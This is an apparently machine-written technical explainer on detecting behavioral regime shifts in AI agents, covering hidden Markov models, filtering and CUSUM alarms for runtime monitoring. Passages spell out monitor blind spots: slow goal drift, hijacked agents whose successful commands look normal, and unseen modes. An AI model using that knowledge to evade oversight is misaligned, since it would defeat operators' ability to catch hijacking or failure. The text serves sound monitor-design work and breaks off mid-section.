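# Detecting behavioral regime shifts in AI agents for runtime monitoring

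## What a behavioral regime shift is and how its detection is measured

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and reads the result before choosing the next one. During a long task, an agent can undergo a behavioral regime shift, which is a lasting change from one stable pattern of behavior to another, such as from steady work to endless repetition, or from pursuing the user's goal to pursuing an attacker's. Runtime monitoring means checking a run while it is in progress, so that a person or program can step in before the run fails or does harm.

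A simple example comes from *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which examined 4,000 attempts by two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, to fix real bugs in open-source software. In one run, SWE-agent, using the small language model Devstral, failed to replace a piece of text in a file named utils.py. It kept trying, 183 times in all, until it hit the run's cost limit.

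The same agent and model did much better on a bug in the web framework Django. In steps 1 to 4 the agent located the faulty file, in step 5 it wrote a test that reproduced the bug, and in steps 6 to 8 it edited the file line by line. In steps 9 and 10 it tried the same edit twice, and it failed both times. The agent then reopened the file, changed a different block, ran its test and submitted a fix that worked.

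Each action with its result is a *step*, and the ordered record of the steps is the run's *trajectory*. *Telemetry* is whatever an outside program can record about the run. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, includes in it the inputs and results of model and tool calls, timestamps, delays, token use and cost. A monitor has to turn these records into numbers. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses 43 numbers per step in its simplest version. Of these, 32 encode the text the agent produced, four measure the model's uncertainty about its words, and the rest cover the type of action, its timing, the length of the output and any error.

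A *regime*, or mode, is a stretch of behavior that follows one stable statistical pattern. In the later regime of the utils.py run, the agent repeatedly issues an edit command on one file and the command fails. The *onset* is the step at which the new regime begins, which in this run is the first of the 183 edits. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026), a study of models' internal activity, defines a regime more strictly, as a hidden discrete state that persists, governs what follows, and leaves traces from which an observer can identify it. The two failed edits in the Django run are not a separate regime because they do not persist.

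Loops this crude have become rarer. *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports that edit-failure loops account for under 4% of failed runs with recent models, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4 in the original SWE-agent paper. The utils.py run is a good teaching example because the change is easy to locate, but in most failures it is harder to find.

### Where the idea comes from

Ethologists, who study animal behavior, record it against a fixed catalogue of activities called an ethogram. Statisticians developed regime-switching models, such as the hidden Markov model, for series whose governing rule changes over time; the tutorial *Dynamic Latent Class Structural Equation Modeling* (2025) gives the example of people who move between high stress, moderate stress and calm. In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed studying intelligent machines as ethologists study animals, and since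 2023 several writers have made similar proposals for language models.

Feuillade--Montixi (2023), in *Studying The Alien Mind*, argued for a "top-down" study of language models through their behavior. A series of posts called *Large Language Model Ethology* presented this approach as a research agenda for AI alignment, though its author was dissatisfied with the rest and left about 80% of the series unposted. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, want researchers to ask what agents do in practice. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has a chapter on behavioral study, partly because the internal workings of large networks are so hard to trace. These works argue for a way of studying models but don't provide evidence that an alarm for regime shifts works.

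In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) come closest to ethological fieldwork. They left thirteen agents on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with no assigned task, then watched replays, drew up an ethogram and had a language model label every stretch of every run. One agent spent its earlier hours climbing, throwing blocks and testing the island's physics. From hour 15, it settled into laying patterns on the ground, a different one each hour. This was a clear change of mode, even though nothing had gone wrong.

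### Shift, odd step, drift and change of task phase

The island runs illustrate the main confusion in this subject, which is between a change of mode and a fault. An agent that is working properly changes mode often. Liu and colleagues divided bug-fixing into three phases: finding the fault, patching the code and validating the patch. The average run passed through 8.39 phases, counting returns to an earlier one, and the maximum was 188. Reading code and running tests produce different commands, outputs and errors, so a detector that raised an alarm at every change in the telemetry would interrupt nearly every run, good or bad.

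Returning to an earlier phase does not always mean that an agent is in trouble. When an agent goes from patching back to reading code, Liu and colleagues use the result of its last edit to interpret the return. A return after a failed edit suggests that the agent misjudged the problem, while after a successful edit the agent is probably looking for tests to run. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model in the study, often alternated between validation and reading on bugs they eventually fixed. Repetition is also ambiguous. An automatic search for wasteful patterns flagged stretches in all three phases, but when the researchers checked a sample by hand, none of the flagged stretches in the validation phase was wasteful.

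Whether a new regime is bad depends on how it relates to the task. A task usually has many acceptable trajectories, since an agent can read files in a different order or reach the same result through different tools. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines the onset of behavioral drift as the step *d* such that the run matches some acceptable trajectory before *d* but can follow none of them from *d* onward. This definition is precise but hard to apply during a run, because nobody has the full set of acceptable trajectories.

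The usual approach is *calibration*, in which the monitor's designer sets the baseline and the threshold on runs known to be healthy. If those runs include ordinary changes of phase, the monitor can treat such changes as normal. Another approach is to follow a simple alarm with a more careful check. In *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a cost-control system for coding agents, a simple rule flags a possible loop, and a language model then reads a digest of the last 24 actions and judges whether the agent is stuck or still making progress. The model is instructed to favor letting the agent continue if there is any sign of progress.

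After an *anomalous step*, such as a command timeout or a failed edit, the work goes on as before, unlike after a regime shift. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) uses *F*₀ for the distribution of a monitored score before an unknown change time and *F*₁ for its distribution afterward. A single odd score can easily come from *F*₀, so only a run of odd scores is good evidence for *F*₁.

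*Slow drift* causes the opposite problem. Each step looks normal next to the one before it, but together the steps take the agent far from where it started, and there may be no single step that counts as the onset. Dubey found that the main monitor caught between 66% and 86% of abrupt goal changes on four of five collections of real agent runs. No monitor based on how surprising each step was caught the slow goal changes, even one that added up small surprises over time with CUSUM, a standard changepoint alarm.

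El Hamraoui and colleagues use "drift" more broadly, for any departure from the task, sudden or gradual. They also point out that a departure need not be continuous. An agent that has adopted an attacker's goal may call a tool that the user's task also needs, and so appear on-task for a few steps before departing again. A lasting change is therefore a change in the overall pattern, and some steps after the onset may look normal. Their recovery method, however, assumes that every step after the onset is off-task.

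### Offline segmentation and online detection

Offline segmentation divides a finished run into regimes. Online detection decides at each step whether to raise an alarm, using only that step and the earlier ones. Cloos and colleagues worked offline. Their labelling model read each complete transcript, so it could use what an agent did at hour 12 to help label what the agent was doing at hour 11.

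In the Django run, an offline method can use steps 11 to 15, which show that the agent recovered, to treat the repeated edit as a minor error within the patching phase. At step 10, a simple count of failed edits is the same as after the second of the 183 edits to utils.py, so an online rule has to wait for more evidence, which delays any alarm. High accuracy in offline segmentation is therefore only indirect evidence that a live alarm would work.

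*Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaving coding agents, lists making the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row as one sign of an infinite loop. A monitor that used this sign as its alarm and counted only failed edits would let the Django run continue and stop the other run at the third attempt, before the remaining 180. If it counted every similar edit to one file, it would also stop the Django run at step 8, while the agent was doing useful work.

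Designers of deployed detectors face the same choice. The detector in OpenHands compares the content of actions, results and errors and ignores superficial differences such as timestamps. Users of Cursor, a coding tool, have reported false alarms. In the bug report *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user describes how the detector cut off an answer because it contained an IP address in binary, which correctly included a long row of zeros. Replying to another complaint, *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, Cursor acknowledged that loop detection can misfire during long tasks with many changes.

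### Measuring an alarm

Most online detectors compute a score at every step and raise an alarm the first time the score passes a threshold. The *detection rate* is the share of bad runs that trigger an alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of healthy runs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate. Dubey sets a false-alarm budget in advance, say 5%, then scores a set of healthy runs, takes the highest score from each, and chooses the threshold so that only 5% of those scores exceed it.

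Some studies count false alarms per step rather than per run, which gives a much lower figure. If each healthy step has an independent probability *p* of setting off an alarm, a healthy run of *n* steps has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of at least one false alarm. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per step would therefore raise a false alarm in about 39% of healthy 50-step runs. Keeping the rate per run near 5% would require a rate per step of about 0.1%. These conversions are rough because real steps are not independent.

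The *average run length to false alarm* is the mean number of healthy steps before the alarm goes off. It is a more useful measure for an agent that works for days without a natural end. Under the same independence assumption, it is 1/*p*, or 100 steps when *p* is 1%.

Two separate measures describe an alarm's timing. *Detection delay* is the number of steps from onset to alarm, which is two for the three-failures rule on the utils.py run. *Lead time* is the time from the alarm to the harm, which may be the end of a failed run or, much earlier, the first irreversible action. El Hamraoui and colleagues call an operation irreversible when the agent cannot restore the previous state at the time of recovery. Rolling back the agent's message history does not restore a deleted record or recall an email. A delay of five steps is short if the agent is only reading files, but the alarm comes too late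 if the agent made a payment at the second step.

Dubey reports an average lead of 4.6 steps, but on simulated telemetry designed to contain signs of failure. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) studies model training rather than agents. It measures the share of a healthy run's budget that would be wasted if a false alarm stopped the run, which would also be a useful measure for agents. Monitors that raised false alarms on 20.5% of healthy training runs would have wasted 17% of the budget of the average healthy run.

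Many studies lead with *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a random failing run above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can mislead an operator who wants an alarm and must choose one. In the invented example below, a detector has scored 100 healthy and 100 failing runs, and we use the highest score from each run.

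| Highest score in the run | Healthy runs | Failing runs | False-alarm rate with the threshold at the bottom of this band | Detection rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 9 | 5 | 2 | 5% | 2% |
| 7 to 9 | 5 | 88 | 10% | 90% |
| Below 7 | 90 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The AUROC, with ties counted as half, is 0.88, which most readers would consider good. The detector does perform well with the threshold at 7, but an operator who can accept false alarms on at most 5% of healthy runs must set it at 9, where the detector misses 98 of 100 failures. The cause is five healthy runs with very high scores, perhaps long jobs with a lot of legitimate repetition, which hardly affect the AUROC. A run-level AUROC like this also doesn't measure timing, so a high score after the harm counts as much as one before it.

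Dubey's monitor had the same problem on AFTraj-2K, a public benchmark with 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs. Its AUROC was 0.745, but at a false-alarm budget of 5% it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging a random 5% of runs would catch. On another benchmark, ATBench, the same monitor had only a slightly higher AUROC, 0.779, but caught 31.1% of the unsafe runs. Dubey attributes the poor result on AFTraj-2K to timing. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the onset, too soon for the evidence to build up, and the monitor caught none of them. It caught 50.9% of the 53 failures that left at least nine steps after the onset.

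## How switching models infer hidden modes from behavior

A switching model treats an agent's regime as a hidden state that selects the rule behind each action. A monitor cannot record the state, so it has to infer it from the telemetry. The simplest switching model, the hidden Markov model (HMM), has three parts:

- The *initial distribution* gives the probability of each state at the first step.
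- The *transition matrix* gives the probability *a*ᵢⱼ that an agent in state *i* at one step is in state *j* at the next.
- The *emission distributions* give the probability *b*ⱼ(*o*) that a step taken in state *j* produces the observation *o*.

The textbook chapter *Hidden Markov Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a climatologist in the year 2799 who has no weather records for Baltimore in the summer of 2020 and must work out which days were hot from a diary of how many ice creams one man ate each day. For an agent monitor, the trajectory plays the role of the diary, and someone must first decide how to record each step. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a study of agents' reliability, describes two ways. One codes each step by rule, from the type of tool, the error code and whether the step is a retry. The other passes the agent's written reasoning through a pretrained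 encoder, which turns it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In *ATLAS* (2026), a language model works out the categories itself. This step requires a powerful model, but a smaller one can then sort new steps into the categories, which keeps the cost per step down.

An HMM assumes that the next state depends only on the present one and that each observation depends only on the state that produced it. Neither assumption is strictly true of an agent, since a language model can reread its record and react to something from forty steps earlier. The same objection applies to animals, and *State-switching navigation strategies in C. elegans are beneficial for chemotaxis* (2025) fits a model of this family to a worm's movements while stating that the worm's behavior need not be Markovian. The approximation is good enough for a monitor if it gives useful probabilities.

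### The forward filter

The forward filter computes the probability of each state after every step, using only the observations so far. Before the monitor sees step *t*, the filter predicts the probability of state *j*, written *r*ₜ(*j*). It then updates this prediction to *p*ₜ(*j*) using the new observation.

Predict: *r*ₜ(*j*) = Σᵢ *p*ₜ₋₁(*i*) *a*ᵢⱼ

Update: *p*ₜ(*j*) = *r*ₜ(*j*) *b*ⱼ(*o*ₜ) / Σₖ *r*ₜ(*k*) *b*ₖ(*o*ₜ)

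A hypothetical agent has two states, Normal and Looping. At each step, it switches from Normal to Looping with probability 0.02 and from Looping back with probability 0.10. An action fails with probability 0.1 in Normal and 0.6 in Looping. The monitor starts with a probability of 0.02 that the agent is looping, and then three actions in a row fail.

Before the first failure, the predicted probability of Looping is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0376. The first product covers an agent that was already looping and continued, and the second covers one that has just started. The update multiplies each state's predicted probability by that state's chance of producing a failure, giving 0.0376 × 0.6 = 0.0226 for Looping and 0.9624 × 0.1 = 0.0962 for Normal. The updated probability of Looping is its share of the total, 0.0226 / 0.1188, or 0.19. The calculation repeats for the next two failures, each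 time starting from the previous result.

| Failure | Predicted P(Looping) | Looping: prediction × 0.6 | Normal: prediction × 0.1 | Updated P(Looping) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0376 | 0.0226 | 0.0962 | 0.19 |
| Second | 0.1871 | 0.1123 | 0.0813 | 0.58 |
| Third | 0.5304 | 0.3183 | 0.0470 | 0.87 |

A failure is six times as likely in Looping as in Normal, so each failure multiplies the predicted odds of Looping by six. A success multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. One success after the third failure would lower the probability of Looping from 0.87 to 0.62.

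The result depends heavily on how common loops are. A transition probability of 0.02 means a working agent starts a loop about once every 50 steps. If the true rate were one in 1,000 steps and the monitor's initial probability of Looping were 0.001, three failures would raise that probability only to 0.27, and it would take five to reach 0.90. A designer who estimates the transition matrix from runs with unusually many loops will therefore get an alarm that goes off too easily on ordinary runs.

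The filter takes little computation. Two states over 50 steps allow more than 10¹⁵ state sequences, but the monitor never lists them, because the latest probabilities contain all the past information used in the next update. Jurafsky and Martin show that the computation grows with *N*²*T* for *N* states and *T* steps, while listing every sequence would take computation that grows with *N* to the power *T*.

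### Filtering, smoothing and Viterbi decoding

The forward filter works online. *Smoothing* is an offline method that combines the filter with a backward pass over the later steps. The backward pass starts with the value 1 at the last step and works toward the first:

*β*ₜ(*i*) = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *b*ⱼ(*o*ₜ₊₁) *β*ₜ₊₁(*j*)

Here *β*ₜ(*i*) is the probability of everything observed after step *t* if the agent was in state *i* at that step. The smoothed probability of each state is its filtered probability times its *β*, rescaled so that the probabilities of all states add up to 1.

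In the example, the filtered probability of Looping after the first failure was 0.19. After all three failures, the smoothed probability for that first step is 0.80. A plot of the smoothed values therefore shows the loop beginning almost at once, although no monitor could have detected it at the time. Smoothing also removes false alarms. If three successes follow two failures, roughly as in the Django run, the filtered probability reaches 0.58 at the second failure, but the smoothed probability for that step is only 0.24.

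*Viterbi decoding* finds the single most probable sequence of states. It uses the same recursion as the forward pass, but keeps only the best route into each state instead of summing over all routes, then traces the best route back from the end. After two failures, the best sequence in the example is still Normal throughout. After the third, it changes to Looping at all three steps. A Viterbi plot of the finished run would therefore show the onset at the first failure, two steps before the method could have detected it.

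Published segmentations mostly show smoothed or decoded states, which are inferred using later trials as well as earlier ones. In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) computed the probability of each state at every trial from the mouse's entire session, and the most probable state often had a probability close to 1. Their accuracy figures also benefit from later trials, because they predicted a held-out fifth of the trials by inferring the state from the other four-fifths. Their log-likelihood on entire held-out sessions is a better guide to live use because it comes from a single forward pass, so the score for each choice depends only on earlier choices.

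Researchers also filter segmentations before publishing them. *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* (Brinkman, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports that analysts of brain recordings typically assign a time bin to a state only if that state's probability exceeds 0.8, and leave the other bins unassigned. Some also drop states whose probability doesn't stay above 0.8 for at least 50 consecutive milliseconds. A live monitor can use rules like these, but they delay its alarms. If it requires five consecutive steps above 0.8, the alarm comes at least four steps after the first of them. A designer can also have the monitor wait a fixed number of steps and then smooth over that window, which gives some of the benefit of hindsight with a known delay.

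### Fitting the model

If someone had labelled every step of a large set of runs, fitting an HMM would only require counting. If 20 out of 1,000 Normal steps came just before a Looping step, the estimated transition probability would be 0.02. The labels usually don't exist, so the standard method uses expected counts instead. This method is expectation-maximization (EM), known for HMMs as the Baum–Welch algorithm. It starts from a guess at the parameters and alternates between two steps.

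In the *expectation step*, the forward and backward passes give *γ*ₜ(*j*), the probability that the agent was in state *j* at step *t*, and *ξ*ₜ(*i*, *j*), the probability that it moved from *i* to *j* just after step *t*. In the *maximization step*, these serve as fractional counts:

new *a*ᵢⱼ = Σₜ *ξ*ₜ(*i*, *j*) / Σₜ Σₖ *ξ*ₜ(*i*, *k*)

new *b*ⱼ(failure) = Σ *γ*ₜ(*j*) over failed steps / Σ *γ*ₜ(*j*) over all steps

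Each round makes the data at least as probable as before, and the algorithm stops when the improvement is negligible. It can settle on a solution that is only locally optimal, so Ashwood and colleagues ran it from 20 starting points for each number of states and kept the best solution. They also used a prior that amounts to adding one imaginary transition between each pair of states. For an agent that rarely loops, this would keep the estimated chance of entering a loop above zero.

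Two more of their choices would carry over to agents. They first fitted one model to all the animals together and used it as the starting point for each animal, so that state 1 meant the same thing in every mouse. A designer could do the same with different agents or model versions. They also simulated data from known parameters to find out how many trials they needed to recover them. They kept mice with at least 3,000 trials on one task, and at least 12,000 on another where the states were less distinct. By that standard, a comparable model of an agent would need between 60 and 240 runs of 50 steps, and more if the mode of interest is rare.

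EM doesn't label the states. It may return a state with a high failure rate, but a person has to read the steps assigned to that state and decide whether they show a harmful loop or a hard part of the job. For live use, the designer then fixes the parameters and runs only the forward filter.

### Modes with their own dynamics

In a plain HMM, observations within a state are independent of each other, which makes repetition awkward to represent. A loop can consist of any action at all, so the model would need one Looping state for repeated edits, another for repeated searches, and so on. An *autoregressive HMM* avoids this by letting each observation depend on the one before. When the agent is in state *k*,

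*o*ₜ = *A*ₖ *o*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₖ + noise,

where the matrix *A*ₖ, the vector *b*ₖ and the amount of noise differ from state to state. The agent's data here could be the embedding of each action, together with its duration and the length of its output. In a loop, each embedding is nearly a copy of the last, so the fitted *A*ₖ would be close to the identity matrix, with little noise, whatever the agent was repeating. For tool calls, which are categories, the equivalent is a separate table for each state that gives the probability of each tool after each other tool. A Normal table might usually have a test after an edit, and a Looping table another edit.

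A *switching linear dynamical system* adds a continuous hidden quantity *x*ₜ beneath the observations. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, write the model as two equations. In state *k*,

*x*ₜ = *A*ₖ *x*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₖ + noise

*y*ₜ = *C*ₖ *x*ₜ + *d*ₖ + noise

and in practice they use the same *C* and *d* in every state. If the observer could see *x* directly, the model would reduce to the autoregressive HMM. The extra layer helps with noisy data because, as *Stochastic Gradient MCMC for State Space Models* (2018) notes, the hidden sequence smooths the observations. For an agent, *y* might contain embeddings, token counts and response times, all of them imprecise signs of something that changes slowly, such as how much of the task is left. The price is a harder computation. An exact filter would have to keep a separate estimate of *x* for every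 possible history of states, a number that multiplies at each step, so a live monitor would need an approximation.

### Telling a changed agent from a changed task

None of the models so far takes account of what the agent is responding to. If a task becomes harder, failures rise, and a filter that sees only failures will move toward Looping. A GLM-HMM addresses this by giving each state its own regression from inputs to behavior. (GLM stands for generalized linear model.) In Ashwood and colleagues' version, the probability that a mouse in state *k* chooses the right-hand side is

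P(*y*ₜ = 1 | *x*ₜ, *z*ₜ = *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*ₜ · *w*ₖ))

where *z*ₜ is the hidden state and *x*ₜ lists the inputs: the strength and side of the image on the screen, a constant, the mouse's previous choice and the side of the previous image. The weights *w*ₖ say how much each input counts in that state. In one state the image largely determined the choice, and in others the mouse mostly favored one side. The image can change from trial to trial without any change of state, because the state is defined by how the mouse responds to it.

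For an agent, *y*ₜ could indicate whether the action fails or repeats the last one, and *x*ₜ could describe the phase of the task, the latest test result and the user's most recent request. If there are more than two possible actions, as when the agent chooses among several tools, a multinomial regression replaces the formula above.

In the two-state example, suppose that half of the agent's test runs fail even when work is going well, because it runs the tests before the fix is finished. A Normal agent then fails 10% of edits and 50% of tests, while a Looping agent fails 60% of both. If the formula's input is 1 for a test and 0 for an edit, Normal has a constant of −2.2 and a weight of 2.2, and Looping has a constant of 0.4 and a weight of zero. A failed test is only 1.2 times as likely in Looping as in Normal. Three failed tests in a row therefore raise the probability of Looping from 0.02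 to only 0.10, while three failed edits raise it to 0.87. The filter that ignores the kind of action gives 0.87 in both cases.

This separation is only as reliable as the inputs, and the agent itself chooses when to run a test. An agent that runs the same failing test forever is stuck, but the model above would never put the probability of Looping above 0.55, however often the test failed, because the input accounts for every failure. Adding an input for whether the code has changed since the last test would help. Inputs from outside the agent, such as a new user instruction, are safer because the agent doesn't control them. If the task changes and no input records it, the change will still look like a change in the agent.

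Inputs can also affect when the state changes. Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025), in *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, replaced the fixed transition matrix with a second regression:

P(*z*ₜ = *j* | *z*ₜ₋₁ = *i*, *x*ₜ) ∝ exp(*B*ᵢⱼ + *w*ⱼ · *x*ₜ)

*B*ᵢⱼ is the baseline tendency to move from *i* to *j*, and the weights *w*ⱼ make state *j* more or less likely as the inputs change. These inputs can differ from those that drive the choices; for the mice, they included running averages of past choices and rewards. For an agent, they could be the number of recent errors, the share of the context window (the text the model can read at once) already in use, and whether the agent has just read a web page that an attacker could have written. If reading such a page multiplied the odds of a switch by ten, a transition probability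 of 0.02 would rise to 0.17 at the step where a hijacking could begin, and the filter would then need less evidence to infer a switch.

In the recurrent model of Linderman and colleagues, the hidden quantity *x*ₜ similarly influences the next switch. They tested the model on simulated laps of an oval track, where the rule of motion depends on the position on the track. It generated new paths that repeated like the original laps, while paths from an ordinary switching linear dynamical system looked nothing like laps because its switches did not depend on position.

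### How long modes last and how many there are

An HMM also fixes the shape of the distribution of regime durations. If the agent stays in a state with probability *a* at each step, a visit lasts exactly *d* steps with probability *a*ᵈ⁻¹(1 − *a*), a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/(1 − *a*). In the example, the mean is 50 steps for Normal and 10 for Looping. The most likely length is always one step, and visits much longer than the mean are rare. With these parameters, the chance that a loop lasts 183 steps or more, like the one on utils.py, is about five in a billion.

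A *hidden semi-Markov model* instead draws the length of each visit from a distribution specific to the state, then moves to a different state. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) offers several such distributions, including one with a separate probability for each length. The model reduces to an ordinary HMM when all the durations are geometric. For an agent, the relevant data are the lengths of its stretches of editing, searching or retrying. Some loops might well be short ones that the agent escapes and others long ones that end only at a cost limit, and no single geometric distribution fits both. The filter needs more computation than an ordinary HMM's because it must also track how long the current visit has lasted.

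The extra machinery is not always worthwhile. In *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011) wanted to divide recordings of meetings into turns by speaker. A geometric curve fitted the lengths of real turns reasonably well, so they kept the Markov form. Their *sticky* HMM adds a bias toward staying in the same state, which stops the model from jumping back and forth between near-identical states. An agent monitor with the same bias would be slower to treat one odd tool call as a new regime.

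Fox and colleagues also did not know how many people were in the room, much as a designer may not know how many modes an agent has. They built on the *hierarchical Dirichlet process HMM* (HDP-HMM), which allows an unlimited list of states and infers how many the data use. It has an overall distribution *β* over all possible states, and each row *π*ⱼ of the transition matrix is a random variation on it. Słupiński and Lipiński (2024), in *The Recurrent Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model*, set out the versions side by side:

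Plain: *π*ⱼ ~ DP(*αβ*)

Sticky: *π*ⱼ ~ DP(*αβ* + *κδ*ⱼ)

Recurrent sticky: *π*ⱼ,ₜ = *κ*ⱼ,ₜ *δ*ⱼ + (1 − *κ*ⱼ,ₜ) *π̄*ⱼ

DP is the Dirichlet process, which generates the random variations, and *α* controls how closely they follow *β*. The term *δ*ⱼ puts all its weight on staying in state *j*, so a larger *κ* means longer visits. In the recurrent version, *π̄*ⱼ is a row without the *δ*ⱼ term, and a logistic regression on the latest observation sets *κ*. For example, a car can become more likely to start turning as it nears an obstacle. Applied to an agent's tool calls and errors, the recurrent version could make the chance of leaving a debugging mode depend on whether the last test passed. *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (Johnson and Willsky, 2012) combines an unlimited number of states with an explicit model of how long each state lasts. All these models need repeated sampling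 over complete records, so a designer would fit them offline.

A simpler way to choose the number of states is to fit models of several sizes and compare them on held-out data, or with a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. Neither method is foolproof. *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026), which segments conversations, found that the likelihood rose with every state added, but beyond eight the new states mostly captured isolated utterances. Even a model that infers the number of states can invent some. In *A cautious user's guide in applying HMMs to physical systems*, Schweiger, Saurabh and Pressé (2025) simulated a particle that only fluctuated within a single potential well, and the model inferred clean switches between states that did not exist. Surplus states do little harm as long as the alarm depends on the total probability of the states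 a person has marked as bad, not on changes of state.

### Modes that never appeared in training

The update step divides by the total over all the states in the model, so the probabilities always add up to 1. If an agent enters a mode that was absent from the training runs, the filter still divides all the probability among the modes it has. For example, a model trained on Normal and Looping has no state for an agent that is following an attacker's instructions. If the attacker's commands all succeed, the probability of Looping falls to about 0.015, and the monitor reports Normal with a probability of about 0.985.

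The quantity that the update step divides by can help. It is the probability that the model gave to the new observation before seeing it:

P(*o*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁) = Σₖ *r*ₜ(*k*) *b*ₖ(*o*ₜ)

If the likelihood of the observations stays low for several steps, none of the known states explains the behavior well. Suppose the telemetry also records which tool the agent calls, and that the agent uploads a file in one step out of 1,000, whether it is in Normal or Looping. If it then uploads files three steps in a row, the uploads don't help distinguish the two states, so only the transition matrix changes their relative probabilities. But three uploads in a row have a probability of one in a billion under either state, which a low-likelihood check would catch.

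Another option is to add a state for unknown behavior. *Detecting Falls with X-Factor Hidden Markov Models* (2015) describes how Smyth added a "novel" fourth state to a three-state HMM for fault monitoring and gave it a deliberately vague emission distribution. Because no data existed on how a system enters or leaves an unknown fault, Smyth set the probability of staying in any state at 0.97 and divided the rest equally among the other states. The fall-detection work widens the spread of the novel state by an adjustable factor and classifies a sequence as a fall if the Viterbi path passes through that state.

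An agent monitor could have an Other state in which each of 20 tools is equally likely. An upload then has a probability of 0.05 in Other and 0.001 in the known states. Suppose Other has a starting probability of 0.01, and the agent has a 0.01 chance per step of entering it and a 0.97 chance of staying there. One upload raises the probability of Other to 0.50, and a second raises it to 0.98. The drawback is that a single legitimate upload is enough to leave the monitor undecided.

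Likelihood is not always the best anomaly score either. *Semi-Markov Switching Vector Autoregressive Model-based Anomaly Detection in Aviation Systems* (2016) tested two scores on simulated flights with planted anomalies. A score based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, beat the log-likelihood on two of three datasets. It did slightly worse on the third, where the sensors gave faulty readings but the changes of flight mode were normal. Both kinds of score also depend on what the monitor records. If it records only whether each command succeeds or fails, a hijacked agent whose commands all succeed produces the data to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a check for low likelihood will not flag it.

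## How changepoint alarms trade delay against false alarms

A switching model gives the probability of each mode, but a designer still has to choose the probability at which the monitor interrupts a run. Changepoint methods start from this decision. In the *quickest-detection problem*, observations follow one distribution, *f*₀, until an unknown time, and another, *f*₁, afterward. The alarm should come soon after the change but rarely before it. These aims conflict, since an alarm that goes off on weak evidence is fast but often wrong. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) lists uses of the theory that include quality control in factories, intrusion detection in computer networks and detecting the start of an epidemic.

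### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The control charts that Walter Shewhart introduced for factories around 1930 compare each new measurement with fixed limits and ignore the earlier ones, so they are slow to detect small changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead. For each observation *x*ₜ, the evidence is the log-likelihood ratio

*Z*ₜ = log [*f*₁(*x*ₜ) / *f*₀(*x*ₜ)]

which is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. A plain running total would sink lower and lower during a long healthy stretch and would then have to climb all the way back. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, never falls below zero:

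*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *Z*ₜ)

The alarm goes off when *W*ₜ reaches a threshold *b*. The same formula follows from treating the onset as unknown, summing the evidence from each possible onset to the present, and taking the largest sum as *W*ₜ. *W*ₜ is zero when no onset explains the data better than no change.

In the two-state example used above for the forward filter, an action fails with probability 0.1 in Normal and 0.6 in Looping. Each failure adds log(0.6/0.1), or about 1.79, to the sum, and each success subtracts about 0.81. With a threshold of 6.9, the alarm goes off at the fourth failure of the repeated edit to utils.py, when the sum reaches 7.17. In the Django run, the two failed edits raise the sum to 3.58, and five successful steps bring it back to zero.

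The threshold of 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000, and it guarantees an average of at least 1,000 healthy steps before a false alarm. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains why, following a 1971 proof by the statistician Gary Lorden. In a healthy run, a single test that starts at one step and adds up evidence with no floor at zero has at most a 1/*γ* chance of ever reaching log *γ*. Running CUSUM is equivalent to starting such a test at every step and stopping when any of them reaches log *γ*. Lorden proved that in a healthy run this takes at least *γ* steps on average.

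### What fewer false alarms cost

Lorden also found how fast any such alarm can be. He measured delay in the worst case, over every possible onset and every possible history before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is an onset when the sum is at zero, because any evidence left over from earlier would only bring the alarm forward. If the average run length to false alarm must be at least *γ*, the best achievable worst-case delay is approximately

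log *γ* / *D*

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *f*₁ from *f*₀, the average evidence per step after the change. CUSUM achieves this delay as *γ* becomes large, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every *γ*.

In the example, *D* is 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81, or about 0.75 nats, the unit of evidence when the logarithms are natural. The delay is therefore about 9 steps at one false alarm per 1,000 steps, and about 15 at one per 100,000. The following figures apply the same formula to loops that are easier or harder to distinguish from normal work, with CUSUM designed for the correct failure rate each time.

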